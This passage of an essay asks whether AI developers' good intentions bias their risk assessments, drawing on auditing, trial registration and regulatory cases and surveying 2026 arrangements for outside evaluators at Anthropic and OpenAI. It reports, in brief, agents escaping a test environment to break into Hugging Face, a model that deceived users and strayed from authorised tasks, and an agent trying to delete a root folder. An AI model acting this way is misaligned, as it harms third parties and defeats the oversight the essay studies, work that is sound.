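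Less evidence is available about other companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's containment was too weak, but judging whether it had underrated the danger would require an estimate that it wrote down beforehand. No outsider seems to have checked Google DeepMind's estimates as closely as METR checked Anthropic's. Most of the known errors are Anthropic's partly because it publishes long risk reports and let METR read a private one, so a more secretive company's lack of known errors does not show that its assessments are better.

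### Errors on the side of caution

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger. Sceptics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive.

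Anthropic also says that it applied the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk that its models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", which suggests that it doesn't always choose the more reassuring assessment.

The best recent evidence against the suspicion that good intentions weaken developers' risk assessments comes from OpenAI. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.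 OpenAI acted on unfavourable results from its own tests, even though shelving the model put it at some disadvantage in a fiercely competitive market.

What this implies about extinction is less clear. A model that lies to its users and strays from its task is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether the company would hold back a model that customers liked very much and only the safety team thought dangerous.

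AI workers have also asked for restraint. More than 1,000 people signed an employees' statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei publicly urged companies to "pace the frontier". People who ask for this can't have persuaded themselves that there is no reason to slow down. But signing a statement is easier than stopping work, and a limit that binds every company also protects whoever is ahead.

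Biologists did once stop their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of genetic engineering, and scientists largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most of the work then resumed under safety rules that required stricter containment for experiments thought to be more hazardous. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

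These scientists believed in the value of their research as much as any AI developer does, yet they seem to have overestimated its danger. Good intentions therefore don't always lower people's estimates of risk. But the first warning came from someone outside the project. The field was also small and relied mostly on public grants, so nobody lost a market by waiting. AI companies would find it much harder to arrange such a pause, even if their staff were just as conscientious.

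### Studies of developers

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about risk with 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks that they had rated as relevant to their own product and explained the order.

The developers prioritized risks that threatened the success of the product. Nineteen of them talked about inaccuracy, which gets worse as an agent takes more steps, and ten about attacks on the systems that agents connect to. One team's agent had alarmed the company's security staff by trying to find and delete a root folder, which can hold all the files on a machine. The developers worried less about effects further from the product, such as lost jobs and users' privacy. They were also reluctant to adopt safeguards that would delay the work or make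 the agent less useful. Many safeguards made the agent less useful because they restricted what it could do.

These data come from actual developers, but they concern ordinary business software, not the most powerful models. Nobody compared the developers' rankings with the harm their products later caused. The interviews show which risks get attention, but not that a good purpose distorts anyone's estimate, since a developer who cared only about sales might have produced the same ranking.

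Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with NASA and Boeing. They argue that competition, a run of successes, divided responsibilities and weak outside oversight led good engineers astray there, and that all four are present at AI companies. They chose the disasters because investigators had documented them so well, and they say that the cases show how organisations drift into failure but not how often. Estimating how often would also require studying organisations that faced the same pressures and had no disaster. The analogy is a good reason to look for the same drift in AI companies, but it isn't evidence that the drift has happened.

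Other researchers worry about the form that risk assessments take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The people writing it know from the start what they have to conclude, which can lead them to ask only whether the evidence allows that conclusion. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, one of them caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the safety case.

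Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, refer to the "inevitable blindspots" of AI developers who assess their own systems, and recommend that outsiders try to refute the developers' safety arguments. They reason about this bias but don't measure it, though one of their calculations shows how much a small bias could matter. They took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, a developer would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each part. If the developer is a little too hopeful and the right figure for each part is 97 per cent, confidence in the whole should be only 81 per cent, assuming the parts are independent. An error of about 2 percentage points in each part, which few reviewers would notice, would make the chance of a flaw look about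 a quarter as large as it is.

Insiders' accounts add detail that outsiders can't get, though each is one person's testimony. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a good position to know, but he had also just lost an argument about resources, and he soon joined Anthropic. He complained that the company took too little care, which it could have done without underrating the danger. The LessWrong commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI described low estimates of the danger, but attributed them partly to who joins and who leaves. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it, and said he was speaking only for himself.

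### Is the weakening predictable?

If good intentions predictably weakened risk assessments, an outsider could predict the direction of a well-meaning developer's errors. Anthropic's four known errors, in the staff survey, the August report, the filters and the letter to Congress, all made its models look safer than the evidence supported. If errors were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in that direction one time in 16. OpenAI's mistake about GPT-2 went the other way, and at least four out of five errors would make models look too safe by chance nearly one time in five. Critics also search harder for hidden dangers than for exaggerated ones, so even these odds make the pattern look stronger than it is.

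There is better support for a narrower prediction, that a developer's public wording will tend to favour carrying on when the evidence about a threshold is ambiguous, as it did in February and August. But a developer with no mission would have had the same reason to choose that wording. To attribute it to good intentions, one would have to show that mission-driven companies favour carrying on more strongly than other companies that face the same competition and give outsiders the same access, and nobody has made that comparison.

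Anthropic's risk reports could eventually provide half of the evidence needed to answer this question. If an evaluator wrote down its own risk estimates before reading each report, whether Anthropic's estimates tended to be higher or lower would soon be more informative than anyone's opinion of the company's character. But at two to four reports a year, a dozen comparisons would take three to six years.

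## Which checks have corrected biased self-assessment elsewhere?

The checks with the best record either gave the judgement to someone who gained nothing from the answer, or made people commit themselves before they knew which answer they wanted. Reminding people to be ethical has done little, and making advisers disclose their conflicts of interest has sometimes made their advice worse. Most of the tests involved people who were lying or cutting corners, so we can learn less from them about sincere people. But checks that don't rely on people noticing their own bias, which they rarely do, should work on both groups.

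### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, four things changed:

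- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

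Near the end, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent of readings.

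Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. Under the old system, the regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, typically less than a proper one would have cost, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

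Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the average reduction, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped those readings.

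The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't assigned them separately. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers later took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

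Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers, whereas the people who played auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment seem to have believed their own biased valuations. Randomly assigning auditors might not cure that kind of sincere bias. Repeating the measurements could still catch it, because a second measurement can reveal an error whether or not the auditor made it deliberately.

Joan's company could use the same approach for its defibrillator vests. A regulator would choose the testing firm, pay it from a levy on all vest makers, and have someone else retest a few vests without warning. This works for misfires because engineers can count them, but it would work less well for a danger that nobody can measure a second time to check the first result.

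### Committing to a measure in advance

People who can choose their measure of success after seeing the results have many chances to find one that makes them look good. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The researchers have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one benefit to report. Registration makes this harder by requiring researchers to state publicly, before they have results, which outcome will count.

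Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57 per cent) showed a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered in advance, and only 2 (8 per cent) showed a benefit.

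Twelve of the later trials did find a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have reported a success. That is about half, close to the old rate. This is the best evidence that choosing outcomes afterwards had inflated the earlier results.

Other things changed along with registration, however. Every later paper named its main outcome, compared with about three-quarters of the earlier ones. The share of papers with a diagram accounting for all the patients rose from 17 to 56 per cent, and journals had begun to ask about financial ties. Regulators were also approving fewer new heart drugs, so researchers may have had fewer good ones to test. Because every trial after 2000 had registered and none before had, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that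 changed around that time.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that the later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives. About 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods. A shift towards outcomes that are harder to improve doesn't explain the fall in the success rate either. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something short of illness or death, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, while only 4 of the later ones did. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the success rate still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

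The 8 per cent may still be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28 per cent) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Oostrom's study is better evidence that registration itself matters, because she compared trials of the same drugs. She found that drug makers' trials lost some of their advantage after journals began to require registration.

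Registering a trial's outcomes in advance fails as a check when nobody compares the plan with the published paper. In 2019 Ben Goldacre and colleagues reported that 58 of 67 trials in five leading medical journals had departed from their registered outcomes seriously enough to need a correction.

A commitment made in advance also fails when the people who made it can release themselves from it. Joan's company had decided beforehand to repeat any test with an odd result on another bench. This sensible rule would have exposed any fault in the vests. But the company also let Joan waive the repeat, even though she had the most reason to skip it.

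### Judging before learning one's stake

People who don't yet know which answer would benefit them have no reason to favour one. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues found that advisers gave more biased advice when they learned about a bonus before comparing two investments than when they learned about it afterwards.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, studied the effect with a simple game:

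1. An adviser recommends one of two products to a client. Product A pays the client $2 with a 60 per cent chance. Product B's chance is either 80 or 40 per cent, and the two are equally likely.
2. The adviser sees the result of one random draw from B. A draw of $2 suggests that B is the better product, and a draw of nothing suggests that A is.
3. The adviser also learns which product earns her a 15-cent commission.
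4. She makes her recommendation.

Every adviser learned about both the commission and the draw before recommending a product, and only the order differed. When the two favoured different products, 79 per cent of advisers who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the draw first. When there was no conflict, the order made no significant difference. Showing both at once was about as bad as showing the commission first.

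Saccardo and Serra-Garcia think that people pay more attention to the draw when they don't yet know what they would like it to show. The remedy takes almost nothing to apply, but it is only partial, since most advisers still recommended the product that paid them more. The harm to clients was also tiny, because one draw is weak evidence. Recommending the wrong product cost a client about 13 cents on average after a draw of $2, or 20 cents after a draw of $0. Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold didn't significantly change the results, although few people took part in those versions.

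The researchers then let other advisers choose the order. When the choice was free, they split about evenly. When seeing the draw first cost a third of the commission, 30 per cent paid to do so, compared with 41 per cent when seeing the commission first cost the same amount. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first, so if this check were voluntary, the people who most need it would tend to avoid it.

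Requiring advisers to see the draw before the commission might still reduce bias among those who would choose the opposite order. The researchers gave a quarter of the advisers the order they hadn't chosen. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who had to see the draw first were less likely to recommend the product that paid them.

Joan has wanted the vest to succeed for six years, so it is too late to hide her stake from her. But she could give the test log to an engineer on another project, remove the product's name, and not say which conclusion would delay a launch. The engineer should write down a conclusion before talking to her, because if Joan explains about the loose cable first, she will reveal which answer she wants.

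### Having to explain oneself

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when having to justify a judgement reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. In the useful kind, he said, people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. They respect the audience but don't know its views, and they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

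Each of these conditions removes an easy alternative to self-criticism. People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree, and people who have already taken a position can look for reasons why it was right. Those who can do neither have to imagine what a critic might say, which leads them to examine their own reasoning.

If Joan learns, before she opens the log, that she will have to explain her decision to an outside engineer whose opinion of the vest she doesn't know, she will probably ask herself why a bad bench should make the other 198 results trustworthy. If she has to explain it to her director, who wants to launch, she will more likely collect reasons for launching. And if an inquiry questions her after she has signed the waiver, which is when most inquiries happen, she will defend it.

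*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, lists research showing that accountability can improve or worsen judgment. Being held accountable has made people estimate probabilities more accurately, hold less flattering opinions of themselves, and take unwelcome evidence more seriously. It has also made people more defensive, more likely to put further resources into a failing project, and more easily distracted by irrelevant details. Tetlock and Mellers were writing about intelligence analysts, but safety engineers also face the question of whether to answer for their results or for their methods.

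Judging people by results is hard when disasters are rare, because a careless reviewer can go years without one. It also gives people a reason to manipulate the results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose from one year to the next, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for some services early. Judging people by their methods avoids these problems, but Tetlock and Mellers warn that methods can become rituals. NASA's managers, for example, followed every procedure before the *Challenger* launch.

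Pressure can also change which mistakes people make without improving their judgement. Suppose a reviewer flags 80 per cent of dangerous designs and 20 per cent of safe ones. Her company then announces that it will sack anyone who passes a design that injures someone. In the standard model of such decisions, she could flag 95 per cent of dangerous designs just by becoming more suspicious, without getting any better at telling them from safe ones, but she would also flag nearly half of the safe ones. That might be worthwhile for defibrillators.

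### Considering the opposite

A simpler remedy is to ask whether you would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this by repeating the experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found fault with the study they disliked. Asking participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. Participants who were instead told to ask themselves the question at each step no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views didn't become more extreme.

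Research on the bias blind spot suggests that people think they are already objective, which would explain the difference. Telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, but asking a specific question gives them something to check. Joan could ask herself whether she would have thrown out 200 good results because of a loose cable. If not, she should hesitate to throw out two bad ones for the same reason.

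This is only a partial remedy, because it relies on the biased person to use it honestly. Listing the weaknesses in their own case helped students in mock lawsuits but didn't reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers. Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that its actual outcome had been likely, apparently because they had trouble thinking of ten. So a reviewer should probably ask Joan for the two best reasons to doubt the vest rather than twenty.

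### Disclosure and ethics reminders

Many professions rely on disclosure, which tells people about a conflict of interest but leaves it in place. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive advice. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, and guessed how much money was in it. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure.

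Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for why the advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount what they said, or they may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned, which would be a form of moral licensing. The experiment is weak support for licensing, because the first explanation is enough to account for the result and there is little reliable evidence that people license themselves in private.

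Later experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict, because those who would have had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts than by warning their clients. That would not help with a conflict people can't refuse, such as an engineer's wish to see her own invention succeed.

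Ethics reminders have done worse. In a 2008 experiment, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then reported how many number puzzles they had solved, and some of them could cheat to earn more. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books.

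Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people. According to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, people who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the commandments (interval -0.09 to 0.31). The reminder almost certainly did not reduce cheating meaningfully.

Another popular reminder was to have people sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. A 2012 paper reported that this made people more honest, but larger experiments found no difference. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its studies.

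Even if a reminder worked on students who cheated, it might do nothing for Joan. The students knew how many puzzles they had solved, so a reminder could only have helped them report the number honestly. Joan already thinks she is being honest, so she could recite her profession's code of ethics and still sign the waiver with a clear conscience.

### The power to refuse

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

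Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was thin. She declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and kept doing so for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors. In early 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some users had suffered nerve damage, and she began asking whether the drug could harm a fetus. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had at least 17 cases, some caused by tablets the company had given to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research.

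Frances Kelsey of the FDA blocked thalidomide because the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe. She didn't have to prove that it was dangerous, and she hadn't predicted the birth defects when she first refused to approve it. The company didn't choose her or pay her. Her access to information was poor, though, since she depended on the company for most of her data and learned about the nerve damage from a journal.

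People remember Kelsey because she was right. A reviewer who delays a good drug can also cost lives, but the patients who might have been saved rarely find out, so a regulator has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. The power to refuse can therefore make reviewers too cautious, and it doesn't make them better judges of the evidence.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a regulator gives much of its work back to the company. One plane crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because a sensor was giving false readings. Barkett and colleagues recount how Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft during development and let it rely on a single sensor, judging the changes acceptable one at a time.

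Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on safety questions. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS within four seconds. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and that the pilot thought the result would have been catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

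In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. These engineers' careers depended on the company they were checking, so they were not an independent check, however conscientious they were.

Delegation has an advantage, because Boeing's engineers know more about its aircraft than any official could. The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. Barkett and colleagues argue that the long record of success had become a substitute for checking. That trust would have done more harm with a new system like MCAS, which had no record of its own, than with a familiar design.

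### Five conditions for a useful check

These studies and cases suggest five questions to ask about anyone who reviews a builder's assessment of danger.

- **Who selects the reviewer?** If the builder does, reviewers have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. In Gujarat, random assignment removed that reason.
- **Who pays?** The fee should be the same whatever the reviewer finds, and high enough to cover doing the work properly. It can come from the industry, as long as no single company controls it.
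- **What access does the reviewer have?** Reviewers need to see the raw results, including those that the builder has explained away, and to repeat some tests without warning. NASA's reviewers could challenge only the analyses that engineers showed them.
- **Who may publish?** Registration works only if outsiders can compare the plan with the results. Barkett and colleagues recommend the example of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the industry, and publishes its findings in full.
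- **Who may stop the project?** Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market, but the FAA's engineers could not hold up the 737 MAX once their managers had overruled them. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity.

The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions combined with surprise checks, because Duflo and colleagues tested these together in a large experiment. The evidence on publication is mostly a comparison of trials before and after 2000, and the evidence on the power to stop a project comes from a few famous cases.

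The conditions also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that surprise checks would achieve little if a plant could still rehire a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit. Similarly, a reviewer who could stop Joan's launch but wasn't allowed to open the two vests that misfired would have to take her word about the cable.

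## How independent are the checks on AI companies in 2026?

No check on the leading AI companies meets all five conditions for a useful review. The evaluators with the best access depend on a company's invitation, which the company can withdraw. Reviewers the companies don't choose must rely mostly on what the companies publish. Governments can stop a release, but they too get much of their information from the companies.

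### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from better access, but its argument is sound. Many dangers depend on how a company monitors and restrains a model, and outsiders can't judge that by testing the model alone.

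In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one at an AI company to March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

In September Dario Amodei promised to make such access permanent and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team had started work by 15 October. The team has six people, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace.

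Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can make METR remove some sensitive information. METR is allowed to tell readers when this has happened and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report, but METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret, but that it had been free to share its main conclusions.

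In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its reviewer, METR, and no law requires it to let METR continue. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't dismiss her for findings it dislikes.

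### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, but their terms are narrower than what Altman promised.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
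- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

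Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but a reviewer the company has tried to buy is in an odd position.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually detailed. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such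 models. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

That last restriction matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, the public would not learn it from Transluce's report. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release.

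Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

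*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers often accept such delays because a publicly known flaw is easier to attack. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a safety claim is wrong, since outsiders who rely on the claim need to know soon.

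In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, so such an employee could hardly admit to neglecting a safety check in confidence.

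Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and was one of three safety employees the company fired that autumn. He knows the subject well, but he may hold a grudge over the firing.

Poor access had limited that investigation. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

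### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its agreements as a way to keep the commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

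*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start a month before there are standards for at least part of their work.

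The accord does not meet the first two conditions, because the companies hire their auditors. The incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat therefore remains, although an AI company has more to lose from a scandal than a small dye works, which may keep its auditors more honest.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as breaking it. That fine is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

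The law doesn't require an outside audit. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but it could comply by describing very little. It may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a law, Joan's company could drop the rule about repeating odd tests, but it would have to explain why in public.

SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or handling the risk of serious incidents. Joan would qualify. A salesman who overheard her talking about the log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. Employees covered by SB 53 may go to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can investigate, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal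 channel.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the version agreed with legislators, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it isn't yet a check on AI companies. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Charnock and colleagues describe Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, though the developer would still choose the auditor.

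The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. There are exceptions, including one for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

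The European Commission comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The companies don't choose it or pay it. Under the Act it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But these enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and the Commission can't inspect models effectively without enough skilled staff.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

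Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

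The gap between best and typical practice was widest in governance, which covered audits, board oversight, transparency and risk culture (whether a company encourages its staff to take danger seriously). The median score was 20 per cent, while a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks didn't provide for a senior executive in charge of risk.

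Many of the frameworks also used wording such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measured their risks against their competitors'. If each company may accept as much risk as its least careful rival, one company that lowers its standards allows all the others to follow.

The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careless company with a thorough document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. Some companies have rewritten their frameworks since they were scored.

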